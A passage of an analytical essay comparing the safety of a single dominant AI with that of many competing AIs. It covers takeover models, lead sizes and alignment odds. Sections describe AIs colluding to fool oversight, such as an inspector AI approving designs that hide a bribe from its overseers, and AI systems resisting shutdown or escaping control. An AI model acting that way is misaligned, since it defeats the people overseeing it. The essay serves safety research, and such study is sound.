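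More rivals also make an attack harder. To end up alone, the leader must beat every other AI, and it must divide its resources among several attacks. If it had a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all five would be 59%. The results might not be independent, though, since one flaw in widely used software could disable several rivals at once. Rivals also add less protection the further they lag behind the leader, so one that started much later than the others adds little.

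The assumption that the AIs can't make a deal is harder to judge. War is wasteful, so both sides could usually gain by agreeing to its likely outcome without fighting. Political scientists give two reasons why they may fail to agree: each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, and neither may be able to trust the other to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both reasons apply here. If the weaker AI makes concessions to the stronger one in return for being left alone, the stronger one can accept them and attack later from an even better position. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds the same two problems especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure.

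AIs might be able to make more reliable promises than states can, if they could inspect each other's code or jointly build a system that neither could disobey. An unbreakable agreement among all the powerful AIs would come close to the "cooperative singleton" that Cotton-Barratt described. Bargaining could therefore prevent a war and still leave a single agency at the top.

Limiting the model to a single round is also a large simplification. A failed first attack by the leader counts as a multipolar outcome, but a multipolar outcome is supposed to last. The leader might try again next year with better weapons, or grow until nobody could resist it.

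### When a small lead becomes a large one

A lead becomes overwhelming only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than the length of the lead. If everyone grows at the same rate and capability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its nearest rival. With a four-month lead, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, 16 times as capable if it doubles every month, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every half month.

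A four-month lead could mean anything from a modest advantage to a hopeless mismatch. How much a given advantage matters in a fight is a separate question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later versions of their model could use an approach common in economics, where each side's chance of winning often depends on the ratio of their resources. The simplest such rule gives each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total resources. The table applies that rule to a leader with a four-month lead, first against one rival and then against five equal rivals who fight together.

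| Doubling time | Leader's capability compared with one rival's | Chance against one rival | Chance against five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 1 month | 16 times | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Half a month | 256 times | 0.996 | 0.98 |

The rule is crude, and real wars don't follow it closely, but it shows how the two approaches are related. Takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome when timing alone decides the contest, but it may be the most important number when strength does.

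Growth might not stay exponential. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the leader slows down first and the others catch up. The diminishing returns to computing power mentioned earlier are one reason to expect this. Power stations and chip factories also take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI is. As long as each successor takes months to train, a short lead leaves time for very few rounds of self-improvement.

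But AI systems may find ways to improve without full retraining. They could learn from experience as people do, or rewrite the software around the model, which programmers can already change in hours. If each improvement made the next one easier, growth would be superexponential, and the leader would keep pulling further ahead.

### Whether rivals would unite, and stay separate

A leader that can defeat any one rival may still lose to several together. The others can see that its growth compounds, so they have good reason to unite before it becomes too strong to stop. In strategy games with several human players, whoever pulls ahead usually faces an alliance of the rest. In the eighteenth century, the European powers repeatedly joined forces against whichever state threatened to dominate the continent. If the leading AI has neither a decisive advantage nor extremely fast growth, such alliances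 could preserve a balance among several AIs for a long time, especially if growth eventually slows.

The numbers above partly support the argument. A coalition of five cuts the leader's chance from 0.67 to 0.29 when doubling takes four months, but barely changes it when doubling takes half a month. Alliances can also fail because the leader buys off one member or strikes before the others have agreed on anything. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered all six of its main rivals, although they had formed alliances against it several times.

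Some of the limits that held back large powers in the past may not apply to AIs. Big companies and empires tend to become inefficient because their members pursue their own interests and struggle to communicate. Thousands of copies of one AI might share the same goals and exchange information far faster than people can speak. A leading AI could then keep gaining from its size long after a human organisation would have stalled.

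The coalition argument also assumes that separate AIs will remain separate, which is doubtful. Human minds can't merge because they are connected only by slow channels such as speech. AI systems can be copied, edited and linked, and they might exchange parts of what they have learned directly. A coalition that began by sharing information could end up as a single mind with many specialised parts.

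Competition might push in the same direction if general intelligence is useful for everything. A more intelligent AI could then do whatever a less intelligent one does and more, so it could fill any role the weaker AI had with a specialist of its own. This is a strong assumption. Intelligence takes resources to run, and beyond some level the benefit may not justify the extra resources. Existing power also has advantages that nobody can copy, such as holding the presidency, which you wouldn't gain by knowing exactly how the president won it.

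Success can also create openings for others. When one kind of predator becomes common, its prey develops defences against it, which leaves room for other kinds. An economy of AIs might stay varied for a similar reason. Distance would eventually limit control too, since nobody can closely control a colony that takes thousands of years to answer a message. But light crosses the space between the planets in hours, so distance offers little protection within the solar system.

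A singleton could form through a merger, without an attack or a lead. How likely that is depends on whether separate minds offer some benefit that one mind couldn't reproduce internally, such as truly independent judgement, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

### How long leads have lasted so far

Data on existing AI systems can at least show how close the race is. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted slightly more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and Epoch's count in the summer of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

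These figures probably make the race look slightly closer than it is. A company can replace its own leading model with a better one, so companies may stay ahead for longer than models do. The scores are also imprecise, so some of the 17 changes may have been noise. In the table Epoch AI published with this finding, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but the margins of error span more than ten points and overlap almost entirely.

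By mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of Astra. This comparison may be more relevant to self-improvement, which requires a great deal of programming.

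The gaps are wider outside the leading American companies. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to an Epoch AI comparison updated around the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the ability that matters most for the fastest kinds of attack, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

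All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that the true gap is probably larger when a closed laboratory is withholding a stronger model. A project about to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to do that, so public data would be least reliable at that critical point.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leads to be shorter when more projects compete, because the gaps between projects are smaller, and longer if progress comes in sudden jumps. The record so far fits both ideas. GPT-4 was an unusually large jump and led for a year, and the lead has changed hands quickly since more companies reached the frontier.

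### Why today's short leads don't settle the question

If AI progress continued at its present speed, a seven-week lead would probably matter little, because the next generation of models would be only modestly better and rivals would have it almost as soon. But if self-improvement made capability double every week, a leader seven weeks ahead would be 128 times as capable as its rivals, even though its lead in time had not grown. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a seven-week lag would be enough for any attack that took less than seven weeks plus the rival's defence time.

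To estimate whether a lead will become permanent, it is therefore more useful to know whether AI is starting to speed up its own development than how the companies currently rank. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in a separate measure from METR, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so a new training method may explain them better than AI doing AI research.

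Since then Epoch AI has found steady progress on the index, with no further acceleration. This isn't strong evidence against self-improvement, because index points don't translate into multiples of ability, so a straight line on the index could hide exponential growth. There are also some signs that AI is helping its developers. Epoch AI estimates that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But more code per day doesn't necessarily mean faster research, particularly if experiments have to wait for computing power.

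A reasonable way to estimate the probability of a singleton is to treat fast and slow self-improvement separately. Suppose you think a leader would take permanent control 80% of the time if self-improvement became very fast, and 5% of the time if it didn't. If you give fast self-improvement a 30% chance, the probability of a singleton is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 28%. With a 10% chance of fast self-improvement it falls to about 13%, and with a 60% chance it rises to 50%. The 80% and the 5% are only guesses, but with anything like them, most of the disagreement about singletons is about how likely fast self-improvement is, which we can't infer from the current seven-week leads.

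## Judging which outcome leaves people safer

Whether to hope for a singleton depends on which outcome is safer for people, not on how likely a singleton is. "Safer" can mean several things. People might survive but live badly, or they might live well in a world that can't recover from its next mistake.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post about whether many AIs could keep each other in check, states a strong preference for living under an AI dictator that faithfully served Vladimir Putin's goals over being dead, because any two humans have an enormous number of goals in common. The post replies to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that treats any takeover of the world by a single power as something to prevent no matter what. Two people who disagree like this could accept all the same probabilities and still prefer different outcomes.

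### Problems that need one authority, and failures that need rivals

Bostrom lists several problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war, and future weapons could kill everyone. A race to settle space could waste most of its resources, and a model by Robin Hanson predicts that this will happen without a singleton. Evolution is also a problem because the agents that spread fastest may not be ones anybody would want. A singleton could change what it takes to succeed, for example by limiting how many copies an AI may make of itself.

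In all these cases, most parties would accept limits if everyone else did, but none can safely hold back alone. A singleton can enforce the limits, but it might not do so for our benefit. A machine with no interest in people could end every arms race by disarming everyone, including us.

Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many goes bad, competitors may overtake it and other states may intervene. Its people can leave, foreign inventions can filter in, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. For example, millions of people left East Germany, and those who stayed could watch West German television. East Germany eventually joined West Germany, which a bad singleton could not do because it would have no neighbour.

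A good singleton could reduce this danger by maintaining a variety of societies within itself, as Bostrom suggests. This helps only while the singleton stays good, because it could end that variety at any time. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) argues that we might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such a system would presumably consult others before doing anything irreversible, which would restore some of the lost ability to correct mistakes. But if the design process failed to make the system humble, nobody would be in a position to fix it.

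### How long a mistake could last

Past tyrannies have ended partly because tyrants died, soldiers changed sides and heirs wanted different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. They use "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the long-term future goes from uncertain to more or less settled. Human extinction would be an example. Their argument assumes AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

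An institution meant to last must first preserve its values exactly. A written constitution doesn't show what its drafters would have thought about a situation they never imagined. An institution with advanced AI could store a whole mind, either an AI or an emulated human, and ask it about new situations. Digital error correction would stop the stored copy from degrading, even over millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents.

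It then needs staff who will carry out those values. Human officials also care about status, sex and their own survival. AI staff might care only about the institution's aims, if someone has solved alignment. The three authors think alignment can be solved with enough time and effort, but they don't predict that it will be. If it isn't, and people keep building more capable AIs, the authors think misaligned AIs could end up in charge permanently.

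Even well-aligned staff might change as they learn. Resets like the ones Shulman described for emulations would limit this, and the institution could restart a saved original for every major decision. It could also put questions to a vote among AIs with slightly different histories. If each of eleven AIs had an independent 1% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. Voting wouldn't help if the same experience misled all of them, but a very conservative institution could keep its AIs away from experiences like that, at the extreme by putting a stop to philosophy.

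The last requirement is to survive threats from outside. An institution with unchallenged economic and military power could build loyal AIs that far outnumbered everyone else. It could watch for people making dangerous weapons, building a rival institution or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption might block the sun for a few years, but an AI civilisation could prepare other energy sources. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation.

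This argument is about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Perhaps hardly anyone would set up an institution whose goals they could never change. The same methods could also protect something good, such as democratic decision-making or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. A world of many agents could also become hard to change. If technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age and AIs served any goal equally well, the existing mix of values might persist. If independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, global coordination might become permanently impossible.

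Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a stable singleton is impossible. Any set of values rests on assumptions about the world, and a successful ruler changes the world until those assumptions fail. The essay's example is liberty, a much less clear idea in America now than in the eighteenth century. A singleton would also need specialised parts, and with no outside enemy to unite them, the parts would start to compete. The essay adds that mathematicians have failed to design an agent that can prove its own future behaviour will be consistent.

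The mathematical point seems the weakest, because an institution can be very stable without a proof that it is, and tests, resets and votes might be enough to keep it so. The point about internal factions is stronger, and nobody can rule it out, since every large organisation so far has had them. But it gives little reason to expect people to survive. A singleton that fell apart after a century could already have killed everyone, and the Palladium essay predicts wars between the factions and concedes that the resulting future may be incompatible with "natural humanity".

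### A 10% chance of alignment, once or many times

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their preference for many AIs on a thought experiment in which each new power-seeking AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats the rest, people have a 10% chance of a ruler that cares about them. If many survive, about a tenth will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second situation is better because people could survive as long as a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned. Even with fewer allies, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

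The thought experiment doesn't specify how many AIs make a critical mass, and the result depends heavily on that number. The table covers a world of ten equally powerful AIs. The middle column assumes a 50% chance that all ten turn out the same way, for example because they all come from one flawed training method, and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | All independent | Even chance of a shared fate | All share one fate |
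|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, so the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ten independent AIs are much safer than one if people need only one or two aligned allies, but slightly less safe if they need three.

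Adding more AIs makes the aligned share more predictable, which helps only if the expected share is enough to keep people safe. In a population of a hundred, that share will almost certainly be close to a tenth. If people need 5% of the AIs to be aligned, they are safe 98% of the time. If they need 20%, their chance of being safe is about 0.2%, compared with 26% when there were only ten AIs.

How many friendly AIs people need depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Thiessen points out in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* that an AI guarding your home can't wait for an attack before responding, since another AI could cut off its power or destroy its processor with a laser. To protect you, it might have to monitor and control a huge part of the world. One friendly AI among ten would then be far too few. If defence were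 easy, a single friendly AI might protect a whole country.

It also matters whether the AIs really are separate draws. A thousand copies of one model are a single draw. Even different models may learn from similar data by similar methods, so a flaw that training fails to catch in one could easily be in the others. xuenay (2016) notes that AIs from a single maker might share goals and information so closely that it would be unclear whether they were many AIs or one AI with many parts. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* considers the ideal case, in which a vast number of AIs each have slightly wrong values, the errors are all unrelated and every AI has equal bargaining power. The errors would then cancel out and the AIs' consensus would match what people want. The post calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly unrelated errors, which seems right while a few companies use similar methods.

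The thought experiment supports having many AIs only if a few allies are enough and the AIs fail for different reasons. Both conditions may hold, but having many AIs doesn't guarantee either.

### Whether the AIs would bargain without us

If ten or twenty AIs survive and none can defeat the rest, they may still find it easier to deal with each other than with us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He thinks the natural result of putting twenty superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They can rely on each other's promises because they can check each other's code, which people can't do.

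He gives an example of how this could defeat an attempt to use one AI to check another. One AI designs microscopic machines and another inspects the designs. Secretly, the designer wants only to make staples and the inspector wants only to make paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs. More concretely, it could hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them. The inspector sees the offer and approves the design, and the people in charge don't know about the offer.

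*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs cooperating this well might also merge or build a joint successor. To the people left out, the result would look the same as a misaligned singleton.

History has many examples of strong parties making deals without consulting weaker ones. European empires competed fiercely but still often left their local allies out of the settlement. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* uses cats as an example. Cats have got people to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care, but people still discuss whether to spay cats without giving them any say.

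One reply is that this level of cooperation may take time to develop. The post predicts that AIs of roughly human ability will be poor at it, partly because evolution selected humans heavily for modelling other humans and nobody is selecting AIs in the same way. During that period, people might still have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into whatever the AIs agree on. Its author doesn't know what the extra time would achieve, though, and is quite nervous about it.

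I think a better reply is that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume some of the AIs are aligned, which would make a deal among the AIs much less frightening.

If two of the twenty AIs cared about people and all twenty had equal power, a fair deal might give those two a tenth of everything. People could live well on far less than a tenth of the solar system, so a guaranteed tenth is better for survival than a 10% chance of the whole. The two are worth the same to someone who wants as much good in the universe as possible and thinks twice the resources would produce twice the good. This reply fails if none of the AIs is aligned, or if the aligned ones are so weak that the others would leave them out of the deal.

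People might also have something of their own to offer. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over each other often settle into arrangements other than conquest or extermination. That is reassuring as long as people have such power. Goldstein expects bargaining problems between AIs and humans, which are a reason to doubt that such arrangements would last. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), the legal scholar discusses his hope that legal rights for AIs could make humans safer, but that depends on institutions nobody has built yet.

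### War among the AIs

If the AIs can't make deals, they may fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could then become a "civilian casualty" even when many of the AIs are aligned. A war over power stations and chip factories could leave cities without electricity or food, even if neither side was hostile to the people living there.

This danger and the previous one make each other less likely. AIs that cooperate well enough to shut people out have little reason to fight each other, and AIs that fight constantly will struggle to stay united against us. A critic therefore can't treat both dangers as nearly certain. The worst combination would be two or three close alliances that each ignored people and fought the others.

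In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that rivalry between AIs could give people some protection. If one AI would gain by exterminating people, its competitors might step in to prevent that gain. This could happen, but the protection would last only while it suited the competitors, and an AI might equally decide to destroy people who were useful to its enemy.

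If people need two aligned AIs out of ten to be safe, a world of many has a 26% chance of safety, against 10% for a singleton. War would have to kill everyone in about 62% of the otherwise safe worlds to cancel that advantage. The risk of war continues every year, so a 1% annual chance of a war that kills everyone would cancel the advantage after about 97 years, and a 0.1% chance would do so after nearly a thousand.

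The calculation assumes that an aligned singleton faces no further risk once it is established. That assumption favors the singleton, but the calculation shows why someone who cares about the very long run might prefer a single gamble. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if lasting conflict were likely enough, taking the one-time risk could be safer. A world of many AIs would be safer over thousands of years only if the yearly danger kept falling, which would require the AIs or people to get better at keeping the peace.

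### Whether competition would wear away human values

A peaceful world of many AIs could still turn out badly for people. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* gives the best-known version of this worry, in which competition forces everyone to give up things they value. AIs can copy themselves quickly, so their numbers could grow until resources were scarce. Any AI that spent resources on something other than growth would then lose ground to those that didn't.

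The loss can be slow and still be nearly total. Suppose two equally large groups of AIs begin to compete. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on looking after people and grows by 9%. After a hundred years, the group that looks after people has 29% of the total. After three hundred years it has 6%, even though it was aligned the whole time and nobody attacked it.

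Growth in the number of AIs might also harm people without anyone intending it. Computers give off heat, and *Cooperation with and between AGI's* points out that a big enough population of AIs would warm the Earth until biological life had trouble. The AIs might dismiss this as our bad luck. They might also decide that uploading everyone was safest and that we weren't mature enough to be asked.

But competition also produced the values we are afraid of losing. Affection and friendship help animals that depend on each other. Curiosity helps them learn, and anger at cheats discourages cheating. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, so selection can favour kindness as well as ruthlessness. Competition can preserve variety too, as it does among predators and prey.

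Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an intensely competitive economy of emulated human minds, in which the workers are still recognisably human. The scenario is a weaker guide to AIs, because emulations start out with human minds and AIs may not.

Competition seems to encourage cooperative values only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, or the strongest can take what it wants. They need something to gain from trade, and they must meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to punish it. They also need limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every time whether a theft would benefit them. An AI that could work it out might have no use for the rule. The University of Oxford's lecture announcement *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) applies similar reasoning to law, which helps people get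 around their poor memories, biases and difficulty in coordinating. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it.

AIs would probably meet some of the conditions better than people do. They could remember every past deal, communicate quickly and perhaps inspect each other for signs of deception. Equal power is much more doubtful, especially if some improve faster than others or merge.

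Even if all the conditions held among the AIs, they might not hold between AIs and people. Values that evolve to support cooperation mostly protect those who can cooperate or retaliate. A society of AIs could be honest, generous and fair to its members yet still treat people roughly as we treat wildlife. The optimistic argument therefore gives us more reason to think the future might contain something valuable than to think we would be there to enjoy it.

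A singleton could protect human values from this pressure if it had them, but the lack of competition would also protect any other values it had.

### Chances to learn, and checks that might hold

The best argument for many agents may be that one can make a mistake without all the others making it too. If ten countries use AI in their courts in ten different ways, some will do it badly, and the others can see what went wrong. A singleton could also run experiments, but the same agency would choose the experiments, judge the results and decide whether to admit a failure.

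Learning this way requires failures that are local, visible and survivable. A corrupt AI judge meets all three conditions, but an engineered disease released by one careless laboratory would spread to careful countries before they could learn anything. For dangers like that, many independent decision-makers mean many chances to fail, so people are safer under a singleton, or at least under an authority that can stop all of them.

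*Gaming the Future* raises the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* replies that the constitution works only because politicians have limited ability to collude. People might make collusion among AIs harder, for instance by having several different AIs criticise each answer and giving them no memory of earlier tasks. The post gives a 50% chance that ideas like these would give people enough time to find a more stable solution, and concludes that checks among AIs would "at best leave humans in a precarious position".

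The post compares that position to that of the Amish today. They are thriving in North America, surrounded by a much more powerful society that mostly leaves them alone, but they were unable to keep their culture going in Europe. A minority can live well at the mercy of a more powerful group, but only for as long as that group allows it.

### What you would have to believe

Whether one AI or many would be safer depends a great deal on how likely alignment is to succeed. If each AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned, a singleton probably means disaster, and having many independent AIs could more than double the chance of a safe outcome. If each has a 90% chance, a singleton is already 90% likely to be safe, so having many AIs can add at most ten percentage points. A 1% chance per year of a fatal war would cancel that gain in about ten years. The more pessimistic someone is about alignment,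 the more reason they have to prefer many AIs to one.

Yudkowsky is as pessimistic about alignment as anyone, but having many AIs doesn't reassure him because he expects them to act together. To prefer many AIs on grounds of survival, you would have to believe that they would fail for different reasons, and that wars between them would be rare and become rarer. You would also have to believe that a small aligned minority could protect people or bargain for them, and that it would keep enough power under competition to do so for as long as people needed it.

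To prefer a singleton, you have to trust the way it would form. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon lead to a single centre of power, either through laboratories working with a government or through an AI that escapes control. These routes carry very different risks, and a federation that states agreed on in advance would carry different ones again. You would have to think that the particular singleton had a good chance of having decent values, or that it would remain open to correction even when nobody could force it to. If lock-in is as feasible as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman believe, this openness matters more than almost any other trait, since a singleton with slightly wrong values could stay in power for millions of years.

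On the evidence so far, a world of many agents looks somewhat safer than a singleton for the next few decades, mainly because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, and a singleton would need alignment to work the first time. This advantage is much less certain over centuries, and it would disappear if today's similar training methods gave all the AIs the same flaw.

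## Safety work for a world that ends in a singleton

If one agent is going to end up in control, people must finish the safety work while others can still stop or change that agent. After that, only the singleton could correct a mistake, and it might not regard the mistake as one. People may not recognise the deadline until it has passed.

Much of the work concerns the singleton's values. If those turn out to be wrong, people could still change them in a system that accepts correction. But then the people who correct it hold the power, and someone has to keep them in check.

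### Leaving people alive and free

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates a minimalist aim from a maximalist one. The minimalist aim is to tie an AI to some plausible account of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. The maximalist aim is to find the best account of human values for a whole society or the whole world. For a singleton, the minimalist aim would be a ruler that leaves humans alive and free, and the maximalist aim would be one that pursues what humanity would want on reflection.

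Some people would settle for less than the modest aim. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. But people could survive in a world like that of the story *With Folded Hands*, where robots protect them from pain and danger but care nothing for their liberty. Yudkowsky (2004) uses the story as a warning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

One way to pursue the modest aim is to give the system a few firm limits and leave everything else to people. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned with, proposes a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. People need these to achieve almost any set of goals, so those who disagree about much else could accept them, and developers can already check accuracy and competence against the facts. But a singleton would also need explicit limits on what it may do to people, because accuracy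 and competence would help a tyrant too, and an honest ruler that follows predictable rules could still write rules that leave people with nothing.

The modest aim gives up a lot. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes an AI that takes over without violence and leaves a flourishing, self-governing human society on Earth, but controls everything outside the solar system. Many people alive today might accept that, but someone who cares mostly about future generations would lose nearly everything they value unless the AI did something good with what it controlled.

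A singleton could also prevent moral progress. One built in 1780 to protect freedom and property as its makers understood them might still be protecting slaveholders.

The modest aim is easier to agree on. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who doesn't know what AI, a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred still wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, and hardly anyone would disagree with him.

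Accepting a higher risk of extinction may not make a system much easier to build. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to any real chance of survival. He thinks getting the risk from there to below 5% would probably take only slightly more effort.

Training a system to respect limits is also awkward. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, produces systems that try to maximise something. Gabriel points out that this probably suits utilitarianism better than theories based on rights. A rule like "never do this to anyone, whatever the benefit" doesn't give the system a score to raise, as "make people as happy as possible" does. The most promising method he reviewed for training under such limits kept to them only approximately.

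Researchers at MIRI have tried to weaken the maximising itself by designing a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top-ranked plans instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a system ranks a million plans, and the ten with the highest scores are disasters that exploit a flaw in the scoring. A maximiser would choose one of those ten. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10,000 would do so only 0.1% of the time. Over a thousand such decisions, however, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and a singleton would make far more than a thousand.

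### What humanity would want on reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the best-known version of the ambitious aim. Yudkowsky introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but follow his volition, which here means what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV would do this for everyone, with much larger corrections. An AI would model each person and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. It would also model how people influence each other as they learn, then act where the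 resulting wishes agreed.

Agreement would depend on how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it extrapolated people far beyond who they are today and found that they would probably prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody now can follow. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

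Yudkowsky began to doubt the rules about agreement almost as soon as he wrote them, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design. He wanted replacement to be easy, since he saw CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what people want. They might want a constitution, a legislature or no AI ruler at all.

He preferred this to a list of moral principles for several reasons. People have hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed ten commandments would ignore whatever the ten left out. A fixed list would also preserve its writers' moral mistakes. And the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", have no right to a bigger say than anyone else.

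Critics doubt that the wishes would ever agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that our best selves would reject. On its account, people instead have the morality of their own culture. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) offers a partial answer, arguing that people needn't agree about everything because they already live together peacefully with different preferences. This works for disagreements about how to run your own life, but not when someone's deepest conviction is that other people must not live as they do.

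The AI would also have to decide how to combine people's wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that people's stated preferences, the preferences that reflect their welfare and their all-things-considered preferences can differ, so adding up what people say they want may not show what is good for them. CEV doesn't rely on stated preferences, but using it still requires weighing one person against another. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst off would produce a different singleton from one that weighs everyone equally.

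Even one person may have no single extrapolated volition. The same person might become a believer after studying the case for religion first, or an atheist after studying the case against it first, and neither order is obviously the ideal one. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, which would give the programmers some of the influence he wanted to deny them.

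Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, argues that coherent extrapolated volition would be wrong even if it worked. He considers it unethical to create any agent that decides humanity's fate, because people want to determine their own lives. In his alternative, an AI would raise human intelligence to match its own before each new round of self-improvement. That would avoid a superintelligent ruler, but he admits that software is much easier to modify than a brain. A developer who didn't wait for humans to catch up would soon pull ahead of the rest.

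In his essay, Yudkowsky answers the charge of imposing a ruler on people by saying that the system would replace itself or shut down if their extrapolated wishes were against having one. But this safeguard depends on the system's predictions of those wishes, which people would want to check. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the person whose volition it is. At a short distance, people could hear the explanation and decide whether they agreed, but at a long distance they couldn't understand the conclusion or tell a correct one from a malfunction.

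Yudkowsky himself now considers CEV out of reach for a first attempt because, he writes in *AGI Ruin*, what the system would have to learn is too strange and complicated.

People who can't agree on a specification of values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing one. Gabriel thinks the main task for theorists is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, whether or not anyone can show that the principles are true. We won't find them by polling everyone. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) discusses the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Most wanted to save more lives, but people in some poorer countries gave extra weight to the lives of high-status individuals, which is hard to justify. Gabriel and Ghazavi would rather look for principles that many traditions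 share, through discussions that include the people affected. This seems right, but such discussions could take decades, and the faster routes to a singleton might take a few years or less.

Work on CEV is also the most likely to be wasted if no singleton forms. An AI that is one of many has to account for what its owner wants and what the law allows, but it doesn't need a theory of what all humanity would want. Methods for making a system respect firm limits would be useful in either world.

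### A system that accepts correction

A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, even when this conflicts with its current goals. Corrigibility is the obvious hedge for a developer who isn't sure they chose the right values.

Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on. A system told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if someone has turned it off. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe the AI researcher Stuart Russell's solution to this problem, which is to keep the system uncertain about its true objective. A system that might be wrong about what people want can gain by letting them stop it.

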